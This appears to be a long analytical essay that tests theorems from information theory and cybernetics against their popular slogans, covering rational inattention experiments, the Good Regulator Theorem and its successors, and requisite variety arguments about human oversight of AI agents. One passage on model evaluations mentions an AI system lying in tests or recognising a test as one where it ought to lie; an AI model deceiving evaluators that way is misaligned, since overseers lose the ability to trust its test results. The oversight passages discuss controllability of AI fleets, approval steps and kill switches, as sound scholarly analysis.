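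The analogy therefore fails the first check, because nothing in the economics corresponds to kinetic energy or its conservation. Mirowski's further conclusion doesn't follow, because the theory of demand passes the removal test without the physics. The potential function that remains, e, is an amount of money.

### Attention as mutual information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, borrowed from information theory instead. In Sims's theory, a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with finite Shannon capacity, which puts a fixed limit on the information they can take in. One purpose was to explain why prices and spending react slowly to news. Later models often replace the fixed limit with a deduction from the person's payoff for each unit of information. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, use that version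 as their benchmark. People choose what to find out, and their payoff is reduced by λ for each nat of mutual information between the state of the world and the signal they receive.

Shannon's coding theorem gives this price a meaning. If someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions of their own design, the average number they need is roughly proportional to the mutual information, so a fixed cost per question becomes a fixed cost per nat.

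In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses. Let v be the state of the world, g(v) its prior probability, and v_i the payoff of option i in that state. A person who pays to tell two signals apart and then makes the same choice after both has wasted money. The best strategy therefore uses one signal per option, and the choice itself can stand in for the signal. Write P(i|v) for the probability of choosing option i in state v, and P(i) for its average over all states. The person wants the largest possible value of

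Σ g(v) [ Σ P(i|v) v_i − λ Σ P(i|v) ln(P(i|v)/P(i)) ]

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner sums over options. The first term is the average payoff and the second is λ times the mutual information. We can hold P(i) fixed while finding the best P(i|v), because replacing P(i) by any other distribution would only raise the information cost. In each state, the expression in brackets is then the negative of a free energy, with λ as the temperature and −v_i − λ ln P(i) as the energy of option i. The free energy identity gives the Boltzmann distribution as the answer:

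P(i|v) = P(i) e^(v_i/λ) / Σ P(j) e^(v_j/λ)

Without the weights P(i), this rule is the logit model, which economists had used for decades to describe choices among products or political candidates. The weights depend on the person's prior beliefs. To find them, we substitute the rule into the objective, which gives λ ln Σ P(i) e^(v_i/λ) for each state, and choose the P(i) that maximize the average of this expression over all states.

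Suppose an employer can hire an applicant or leave a post empty. A good hire gains the employer $500, a bad one loses $500, an empty post gains nothing, and attention costs $500 per nat. If half the applicants are good, the employer hires 73.1% of the good ones and 26.9% of the bad ones. Reading applications this carefully brings in an average of $116 per applicant and costs $55 in attention, leaving about $60. Being certain about every applicant would bring in an average of $250 per applicant but cost $347.

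| Applicants who are good | Good applicants hired | Bad applicants hired | All applicants hired | Hires who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

When 60% of applicants are good, the employer reads less carefully and hires nearly half of the bad ones, but the chance that a new hire is good stays at 73.1%. Once more than 73.1% of applicants are good, the employer stops reading and hires everyone.

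The weights also remove an old objection to the logit model. If travellers choose a train and a red bus equally often, the ordinary model predicts that adding an identical blue bus will cut the train's share from a half to a third. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are equivalent treats them as one option, so the train's share stays at half.

### What the experiments found

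Unlike the energy analogy, this theory has symbols that an experimenter can set or estimate from people's choices. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students at New York University and Columbia a screen of 100 red and blue balls. The students were asked to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red.

| Symbol | Counterpart in the experiment | How the experimenter obtains it |
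|---|---|---|
| v | Number of red balls | Sets it |
| g(v) | Chance of each number, announced beforehand | Sets it |
| v_i | Points towards the chance of a prize, or dollars | Sets it |
| P(i\|v) | How often people choose option i in state v | Counts it over 50 to 75 repetitions |
| λ | Payoff given up per nat | Calculates it from the other four |

There was no time limit, so anyone who wanted to be certain could count the balls. Students who made mistakes were saving themselves effort.

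In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, 28 students saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal chances. They could take a safe 50 points or gamble on an option that paid slightly more with 51 red balls and less with 49. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51 red balls, the share choosing the original gamble rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. The new option had given students a reason to look closely, and those who did found out when the original gamble was worth taking. This can't happen in theories where people's tastes vary at random, or where they receive a signal of fixed quality, because in those theories adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

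A second experiment with 52 students varied the reward for correctly identifying which of the two numbers was on the screen. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. This counts against Sims's original version of the theory, in which attention has a fixed limit and higher rewards should make no difference. The result agrees with the general version, in which people weigh the benefits of information against some cost, and 81% of the students showed no significant departure from it. But the general version predicts only that people use what they learn sensibly and that accuracy doesn't fall as rewards rise.

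Assuming a constant cost per nat of mutual information, λ, gives a much stronger prediction, that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer should equal the reward divided by λ. An accuracy of 67% at 5 points implies that λ is about 7 points per nat. People playing for 95 points should then make only one or two mistakes per million choices, but they made 250,000. Averages can exaggerate the failure, because when people's costs differ, the group's accuracy rises more slowly with reward than the formula for one person implies. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of reward levels for individual students. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted 66 times and significantly faster 8 times. An earlier paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had also found people less responsive to incentives than the model implies.

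A third experiment, with 54 students, tested the pattern in the hiring table by raising the announced probability of one state from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. The results were mixed. Only about 30% of the students who should have stopped looking, according to the model, always chose the likelier option, though this share was well above that of students who should have kept looking. As the model predicts, students who kept looking mostly ended up as confident as they had been when the probability was 50%.

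The clearest qualitative failure came in an experiment where 23 students had to say whether more than 50 balls were red, when the number could lie anywhere in a range as wide as 41 to 60. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from an even split. If the effort of attention depended only on mutual information, they should have been right as often with 51 red balls as with 60, since the payoffs were the same. In Shannon's entropy, the states are only labels, and shuffling the labels leaves the entropy unchanged. That suits a telegraph company, which can give any two messages codes that are easy to tell apart, but a person looking at coloured balls can't choose the code.

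### Repairing the cost function

These failures show that the model needs correcting because the utility given up per nat of information is not constant and some states are harder to tell apart than others. No experiment measures "utility plus expenditure", so Mirowski's critics and defenders had no similar way to correct it.

Dean and Neligh tried two separate changes to the cost of information. One raised mutual information to a power, and the other replaced Shannon's entropy with a more general formula that has one extra parameter. To make similar states harder to distinguish, they used a proposal by Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, which groups neighbouring states and adds a cost for distinguishing states within each group. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only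 within a column.

| Cost of attention | Varying rewards | Many possible states | Both experiments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| With neighbourhoods | 379 | 326 | 1,690 |
| With neighbourhoods and a power | 55 | 334 | 670 |
| With neighbourhoods and general entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

Each change improves the fit where it would be expected to. Neighbourhoods improve it when there are many states, but make no difference in the experiment with varying rewards, which has only two. The power and the general entropy improve it in the experiment with varying rewards, but make no difference when there are many states. The journal version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2023), also favours a cost function that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to distinguish.

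The repair is incomplete. In the data on rewards, the best-fitting power is 4.23, so doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19. In the data on many states, it is 0.94, which makes the cost slightly less than double. A single compromise value fits both sets of data reasonably well, but Dean and Neligh chose the new formulas after seeing how the old one failed, and fitted them to the same choices. A stricter test would be to fix the power in advance and predict behaviour in a new task.

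Maćkowiak and colleagues defend mutual information for situations in which people can get information in any form they like. A student who could ask somebody "which colour has more balls?" would find a split of 49 to 51 as easy to judge as one of 10 to 90. On this view, the experiments with balls tested the formula outside its proper range. The defence is reasonable as long as economists define that range before seeing the results. They could, for instance, let people design their own yes-or-no questions and buy the answers at a fixed price each. According to the coding theorem, the formula should work best in that setting.

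## Check what the theorem proves, with the Good Regulator Theorem

A reader who knows what the symbols stand for still has to compare the theorem with the sentence people quote from it. That sentence is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is the part of a system that chooses responses to keep an outcome within bounds. Conant and Ashby believed they had shown that building a model is necessary rather than optional. In their view, someone designing air traffic control could begin with a model of the traffic without fearing that the work would be wasted, and neurologists would know that a brain must form models of its environment if it regulates successfully and efficiently.

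### The proof

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. The regulator sees S exactly and may choose its response at random. Regulation counts as successful when the Shannon entropy of Z is as low as possible.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, with equal probability. The table gives the state of a room for each response.

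| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | cold |
| Hot | hot | hot | comfortable |

One regulator responds correctly to mild and hot weather, but in cold weather it tosses a coin between heating and doing nothing. The room is then comfortable five times in six and cold once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats in cold weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

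A regulator can be improved in the same way whenever it sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system. Moving a small probability ε from an outcome with probability q to one with probability p changes the entropy by about ε log(q/p), which is negative if p is larger than q. The regulator can therefore lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is likelier overall. If the two are equally likely, favouring either one lowers it. So a regulator that already achieves the lowest possible entropy must produce a single outcome in each state.

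This argument still allows some randomness. If the building has two identical heaters, a regulator can toss a coin to choose between them without changing the room. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex" and replace the coin toss with a fixed choice. The theorem proves only that the resulting regulator assigns one response to each state, so R is a deterministic function of S.

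The word "every" in the title is too strong, since the regulator with the coin toss is just as successful. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, also doubts that less randomness means a simpler regulator, because a device without noise may be harder to build.

### Why a function need not be a model

Conant and Ashby call R a model of S because R is a function of S, but a function can give the same value for every input. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. Here S is the position of the hole, R is the angle of the putter and Z is whether the ball goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a good regulator because it keeps the entropy of Z at zero without any randomness. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, but because that function is constant, the angle carries no information about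 where the hole is.

The theorem's definition of success is just as permissive. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F counts as better than one that lets the room drift between 68°F and 72°F, because its outcome has almost no entropy. Conant and Ashby started with a definition that included a set of good outcomes, but their proof uses only entropy.

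The removal test from earlier gives a fair summary of what the Good Regulator Theorem proves. Someone who can see the state of a system and wants the outcome to be as predictable as possible gains nothing by choosing actions at random. This is true and has a neat proof, but it doesn't mention models.

### The slogan in arguments about AI

Many writers nevertheless cite the theorem as proof of what its title claims. Thobani lists examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including a claim that the brain must "build and use" a model of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an attempt to derive machine consciousness from the theorem, but accepts that the theorem proves regulators need internal models. By contrast, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

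An example from alignment is *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, an August 2025 forum post about the tests that developers use to find out what an AI system can do and whether it is honest. The post treats the evaluator as a regulator that should produce "pass" when the AI system and its task together have a desired property, and "fail" otherwise. It concludes that evaluators will need increasingly complicated models, first of the task and eventually of the AI system itself.

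If Z is the verdict, an evaluator that ignores the evidence and passes every system counts as a good regulator, because its verdict has zero entropy. A useful verdict has to vary with the property under test. If Z is instead whether the verdict is correct, Z has zero entropy when the evaluator is always right, but also when it is always wrong, like the thermostat at 350°F. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees S exactly. Here S would include whether the system is honest, and evaluation is difficult because nobody can see this.

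A reader of the post made a similar objection, asking how the validity of evaluations connects to the theorem at all. Hidden properties are hard to measure in any science, and the reader recommended measuring simple things and validating those measurements extensively. The post's practical worry does not depend on the theorem. A system that lies in a test may intend to deceive, or may have recognised the test as one where it ought to lie.

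### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more rigorous relative of the theorem. Its classical form applies to linear systems (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*). To cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, and to keep doing so despite small changes in the equipment, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances. For example, a controller that cancels a steady hum at 50 hertz must contain something that can oscillate at 50 hertz. Nonlinear systems need further assumptions, and no equally complete result covers them in general.

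Thobani examines a more abstract version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. It divides the world into a source of disturbances, the equipment to be controlled and the controller, and makes four assumptions:

- The state of the source determines the states of the equipment and the controller.
- While regulation is perfect, the full history of the controller reveals the source's initial state.
- Regulation becomes perfect, at least in the long run.
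- While it is perfect, the controller receives no error signal and its next state depends only on its present one.

Different states of the source therefore always correspond to different states of the controller. This excludes the fixed putter, but Thobani argues that it still allows things nobody would call models. When a bicycle rolls over bumpy ground, the length of its suspension spring tracks the height of the terrain, and with suitable definitions the spring meets all four assumptions. Nothing on the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict the terrain, and the spring can't simulate the next bump without touching it.

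An engineer could add the condition that the source must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock above the waterline or drags it to the seabed, where it stays. If the rock's radioactive emissions serve as a clock, its position and the time determine the height of the current wave. Only someone who already knows the waves can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups that match high and low waves. Because the rock regulates nothing, the example is an objection to the definition of a model and does not affect the mathematics. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that a controller can use.

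### Wentworth's information bottleneck

A better theorem needs a situation in which a regulator can succeed only by storing something that deserves to be called a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, constructs one by separating the time when information arrives from the time when the regulator uses it. The regulator first receives data X about the system and stores some of it in a memory M. It then receives further data Y, which in effect determines which game it has to play, and chooses its response using only M and Y.

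Wentworth makes four assumptions. The regulator maximises expected utility rather than minimising entropy. Information arrives in two rounds. The memory M holds as little information as possible without making the decisions worse. Finally, the games vary enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state S, at least one game has a different best response for each value. He concludes that M matches the posterior distribution of S given X one to one, though it may store that distribution in any code.

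Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer in the morning and may keep only a short note. In the evening someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains the next day, at a price the forecaster can't know in advance. If one reading implies a 30% chance of rain and another implies 40%, the note must distinguish them, because a ticket at 35 cents is worth buying only at 40%. Two readings that both imply 30% must get the same note, because recording the difference would take up space without ever changing whether to buy. The note therefore records the probability of rain and nothing else about the barometer. If every ticket cost 50 cents, "don't buy" would be enough for both the 30% and 40% readings.

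The result depends on the memory being minimal. Otherwise, the forecaster could write down the exact reading and work out the probability of rain in the evening. The note would still determine that probability, but it would be a record of the data rather than a model of the weather.

One reader thought the result could be used to prove that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks build and use internal models. Several of those conditions are demanding. No trained network is exactly optimal or keeps exactly the minimum information, and the theorem doesn't limit how far a nearly optimal network's memory can differ from the posterior. Many language models can also access their whole input when they answer, so they don't have the forecaster's bottleneck. The result gives researchers a reason to look for something like a posterior in systems that must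 compress information before its use is determined, but they would have to examine the inside of a particular network to claim that it contains one.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 applies to regulators that are far from optimal. Let X be the state of the environment, A the action and Y the state afterwards. *Proof Explained* distinguishes blind policies, whose action can't depend on X, from sighted ones, whose action can. The theorem limits how far a sighted policy can reduce entropy:

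H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here I(X;A) is the mutual information between state and action, and B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any initial distribution of states. The proof treats each action separately. On the occasions when the policy takes a given action, it does the same as a blind policy that always takes that action, so the entropy over those occasions falls by at most B. Averaging over actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B. The inequality follows because H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A) and H(Y|A) ≤ H(Y).

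A guessing game illustrates the quantities. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string of their own. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match, and otherwise outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees none of the bits does best by always entering the same string, such as 11111. This turns only one of the computer's 32 strings into 00000, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first two bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones, which matches four strings. A player who sees all five bits matches every string, so the output is always 00000.

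The largest entropy reduction B that a blind player can achieve, across all initial distributions, is 1 bit, because a fixed entry merges at most two of the computer's strings. An observer who knows how much the entropy fell can subtract this bit to get a lower bound on the information the player used.

| Bits the player sees | Output entropy (bits) | Reduction from 5 bits | Information an observer can infer |
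|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The inference is safe but weak. We learn nothing from it about a player who sees three bits, and it underestimates the information of a player who sees all five. It also works in only one direction. A player could see the whole string and enter its opposite, changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The action would then share five bits of information with the environment, but the two strings would never match and the entropy would not fall.

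The theorem implies that if an AI system makes its surroundings more predictable than any policy that ignores them could, its actions must depend on the state of those surroundings when it acts. Noise-cancelling headphones meet this condition, unlike foam earplugs. But the headphones may only respond to each sound as it arrives, so the theorem doesn't show that a system stores a model, predicts anything or plans. And since entropy doesn't measure how desirable outcomes are, a large reduction in entropy is no evidence that the system is pursuing a particular goal.

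### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple devices that do their jobs without an apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile these devices with the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They show that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

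Their regulator has an internal state x, which determines its action and changes with what it senses. The environment has a state y, and an observer chooses a set of good combinations of x and y. The regulator is good if this set contains a non-empty subset, called the regulating set, that the dynamics never lead out of. The observer can then read each x as the belief that the environment is in one of the states y that the regulating set pairs with x.

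Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools to 20°C and off when it warms to 24°C, and the temperature never overshoots either threshold by more than a degree. Whenever the heating is on, the temperature is between 19°C and 24°C, and whenever it is off, between 20°C and 25°C. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's two beliefs. If the current belief is true, the next one will be too, because the system never leaves the regulating set. The proof works the same way. The agent may forget details it no longer needs, but it can't rule out a state that is still possible.

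The theorem assumes little beyond deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They don't yet have a way to measure where a system falls between these extremes.

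By the theorem, an engineer can therefore describe a successful AI controller as if it had beliefs about its environment. The same description fits a doorstop, so it isn't evidence that the controller tracks its environment. The attributed beliefs also depend on where the observer draws the agent's boundary, what goal the observer assigns it and which regulating set the observer uses. Evidence of tracking has to come from how those beliefs change with what the system senses.

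### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to proving what the title of the original Good Regulator paper claims. They reject the original theorem because a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. They define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Their theorem shows that anyone can calculate such estimates from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent.

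The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change. The agent sees the current state and chooses without randomness. It can receive goals made of several steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and n is the largest number of steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate differs from it by at most

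√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The calculation uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and achieve either at most k openings or more than k, indicating its choice with its first action. As k increases, a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the median number of openings, which is 30. Dividing by 100 gives the estimate 0.30. One hundred pushes make a goal of 201 steps, so with δ = 0.1 the formula guarantees an error of at most about 5 percentage points. The same method works for any transition in any environment of this kind and doesn't require looking inside the robot.

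An agent whose goals concern only the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. If its goal is to have the door open immediately, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested whether the method works when its premise fails. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with longer records could handle goals with more steps, but every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average. Their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was now the longest goal length at which the agent's average shortfall from the best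 possible performance stayed within 4%. This is encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than those that deployed AI systems deal with.

Even when the premise holds, the guarantee can be too loose for rare events. If a push breaks the door once in a thousand times, the same 100 pushes guarantee only that the estimate is within about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned about an unlikely accident. This matters because Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents to check the safety of their plans.

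*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole environment, provided that δ is below one half. It even covers an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent needs the probability only to decide which result to announce. It can then wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. Cifuentes points out that the extension depends on stating goals in terms of the real state of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment.

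The theorem supports the claim that if an AI agent is competent at the goals in the proof, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the dynamics of its environment. Richens and colleagues add that this doesn't show whether the agent uses the information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Success on ordinary benchmarks doesn't establish that an agent has this competence. The proof needs only a small selection of goals, but they are unusual and involve counting the results of repeated attempts. The failure rate δ is also relative to the best possible performance, which for these goals depends on the same probabilities that the method is supposed to reveal.

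Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that the premise can't hold for goals of unlimited length. An imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals that depend on a single probability. An agent can then fail elsewhere without invalidating the result, and when δ is small the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. But their basic algorithm takes the true probability as an input and issues a certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with it. An engineer can therefore use it to confirm that a robot has learned how often the door sticks only if someone has already measured that frequency.

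## Check what is counted when requisite variety is applied to oversight

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well a regulator with a given number of responses can control an outcome. It is often summarized as "only variety can absorb variety". Some writers on AI infer from it that people can't oversee AI systems, because the systems can behave in far more ways than a person can respond. The law's proof is sound, but whether it supports this inference depends on what those writers count as a disturbance, a response and an outcome.

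### The proof and its premise

Imagine a clock with only an hour hand. A knock can leave the hand at any of the twelve hours. Someone can then leave it there or move it forward by one or two hours. The clock also has a reset button that returns the hand to 12. The table gives the final position after five of the twelve possible knocks.

| Hour after the knock | Leave it | Forward 1 hour | Forward 2 hours | Reset |
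|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Leaving aside the reset button for now, none of the other three columns contains the same hour twice, and this remains true with all twelve knocks in the table. Under any fixed response, then, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, which is the premise of the law. If twelve disturbances share three responses, at least one response must be used for four or more of them, and those four end in different outcomes. So at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain, however the person responds. Moving the hand forward to the next multiple of three achieves this minimum, because the hand then always ends at 3, 6, 9 or 12. Getting it to 12 every time would take twelve different movements.

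In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about variety:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the clock, 3.58 bits minus 1.58 bits leaves 2 bits, which is the logarithm of four outcomes.

The reset button doesn't satisfy the premise. Someone who has only that button has one response to twelve disturbances, yet always gets the hand to 12. An AI system's stop button works the same way if stopping is safe no matter what the system was doing.

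A small change makes the formula cover both cases. Let k be the largest number of disturbances that any single response turns into the same outcome. The number of outcomes is then at least

disturbances / (responses × k)

For the three movements, k is 1, which gives Ashby's result. With the reset button, k is 12, so the bound falls below one and the formula no longer rules anything out. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a similar correction, subtracting a term K for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Thick walls, for example, even out brief changes in the weather before a thermostat has to act. A buffer that merges disturbances in pairs makes K one bit, which would reduce the minimum number of outcomes for twelve disturbances and three responses from four to two.

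### Entropy and Shannon's correction channel

Counting treats a common disturbance and a rare one alike. The entropy form of the law takes their probabilities into account. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. Under the premise, anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome and the outcome from the disturbance, so H(Z|R) = H(D|R). Learning the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R), and therefore

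H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The mutual information I(D;R) is never larger than H(R), so the first version is stricter and implies the more familiar one, H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R). If someone moves the clock hand by an amount chosen at random, H(R) is 1.58 bits but I(D;R) is zero, and the hand's position remains as uncertain as it was after the knock. A large repertoire of responses helps only if the choice of response depends on the disturbance. The stricter version is also the Touchette–Lloyd inequality for cases where no blind policy can reduce entropy.

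The entropy form can miss rare events. If one disturbance happens 89% of the time and eleven others happen 1% of the time each, their entropy, H(D), is only 0.88 bits. Three responses can carry up to 1.58 bits, so the entropy form sets no positive lower limit on the entropy of the outcomes. But dividing twelve disturbances by three responses leaves at least four possible outcomes. Anyone concerned about a rare disaster therefore needs this count as well as the entropy, which is an average.

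*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991; reprint of a 1958 paper) connects the law with Shannon's tenth theorem. Shannon imagined an observer who sees the message both before and after it passes through a noisy line, and sends corrections along a second channel. If the line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong at random, the observer has to send about 81 bits a second to correct nearly all the errors. If the correction channel has less capacity than that, some of the uncertainty must remain. In Ashby's version, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator. The premise holds on Shannon's line because changing the wrong digit adds another error, so different errors need different corrections.

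### What writers on AI count

*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to another reprinted paper by Ashby, notes that many later references to the law distort it or have little to do with what Ashby wrote. The most common mistake in the AI literature is to count the things a system can do instead of the responses those things require.

A forum post on controlling advanced AI avoids this slip in its definition. It sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and defines the requisite variety of a set of disturbances as the size of the smallest set of responses that can produce an acceptable outcome for each one. If 12 o'clock is the only acceptable position, a clock has a requisite variety of 1 if there is a reset button and 12 if the only responses are movements by a fixed number of hours. Someone with too few responses cannot handle every disturbance,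 whether or not Ashby's premise holds, but this is true almost by definition, as the post concedes.

The post then imagines people supervising an AI system that is completely honest and asks for a decision whenever it is unsure. It describes four possible futures:

- The decisions outgrow human thinking, and people lose control even though the system wants them to keep it.
- People enhance their own minds and keep up.
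- The system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions per day stays about the same.
- People need to convey only a finite amount of information about what they want, and can then stop supervising.

In the last case the amount might be small or comparable to a full description of a human brain. The post describes the third future as extremely lucky but doesn't estimate how fast the number of required responses would grow. A thousand new kinds of problem would not raise that number if existing responses already dealt with them.

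In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the law to AI agents, programs that use software tools to work through multi-step tasks, but they leave out the premise about different outcomes. They say an agent can complete tasks robustly only if its possible outputs and its distinguishable internal states each have at least as much variety as its environment. But an agent that shuts down a server when the disk is nearly full needs only two internal states and two outputs, even though the server can be in an enormous number of states.

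Counting outputs also hides what is missing when an agent does fail. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of insufficient variety is a programming agent that has only text-editing tools and can't manage the other software its program depends on. This agent can write an enormous number of different files but lacks the output it needs. They come close to a better rule when they recommend that agents work with a compressed set of distinctions relevant to the task. They also recommend that agents pause for human approval before risky actions. The simplest approval step gives a person two responses, yes and no, to any number of possible actions.

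In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and treat requisite variety as one of its four requirements. They include strength, speed and reach in variety, so a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a firefighter whose hose is too short. Ashby's variety is a different quantity. A heater with a thousand settings between zero and one kilowatt has more variety in his sense than a ten-kilowatt heater that is either on or off, but only the ten-kilowatt heater may be able to warm the room.

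Chin and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and effective variety is more useful for oversight. Intrinsic variety is what a system can do, and effective variety is what it will do given how it makes decisions. For example, an army may have enough troops but be unable to move them to where the enemy attacks. Chin and colleagues apply the law only to effective variety. In the entropy form, I(D;R) plays a similar role because it depends on the responses people actually make, not the ones listed in the manual.

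### An inequality that no overseer can fail

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, draw the strongest conclusion. Their framework is for companies that run large numbers of AI agents, and part of it concerns the people who supervise them. They write A for the agents' behaviour and O for the oversight system, and require

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

They argue that the variety of behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents and tools, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically". However, the right-hand side of the inequality is the mutual information between A and O, which cannot exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore satisfies the inequality, even one who is asleep, for whom both sides are zero. To get a condition that an overseer could fail, we would have to replace H(A|O) with the entropy of the outcomes that the company will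 tolerate, and then show that Ashby's premise holds.

Telukunta and colleagues also give a second condition, which can fail:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

Here G is the gain from tools that help supervisors, such as automatic alert sorting and summaries of what the agents did. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. They also suggest that regulators ask for the calculation as evidence of the effective human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If regulators did, a company's legal position could depend on how it counts.

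The required gain can depend heavily on whether V is a count of behaviours or the logarithm of that count. Ten agents that each choose among eight actions have 8¹⁰ joint behaviours, about a billion. If V is this count, adding an eleventh agent multiplies the required gain by eight. If V is the base-2 logarithm, it rises from 30 bits to 33, and the required gain rises by only a tenth. Telukunta and colleagues write that V grows combinatorially, which suggests a count, but few managers would believe that one more agent requires eight times as much supervision.

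Taking the logarithm doesn't show whether the supervisor has enough responses either. If a supervisor can allow or block each of the ten agents separately, its responses have 10 bits of variety, against 30 bits for the agents' behaviour. Those responses are enough if blocking is a safe answer to every harmful action, despite the 20-bit difference. Telukunta and colleagues themselves recommend responses of this kind, including kill switches for single groups of agents and for the whole fleet, with drills every quarter.

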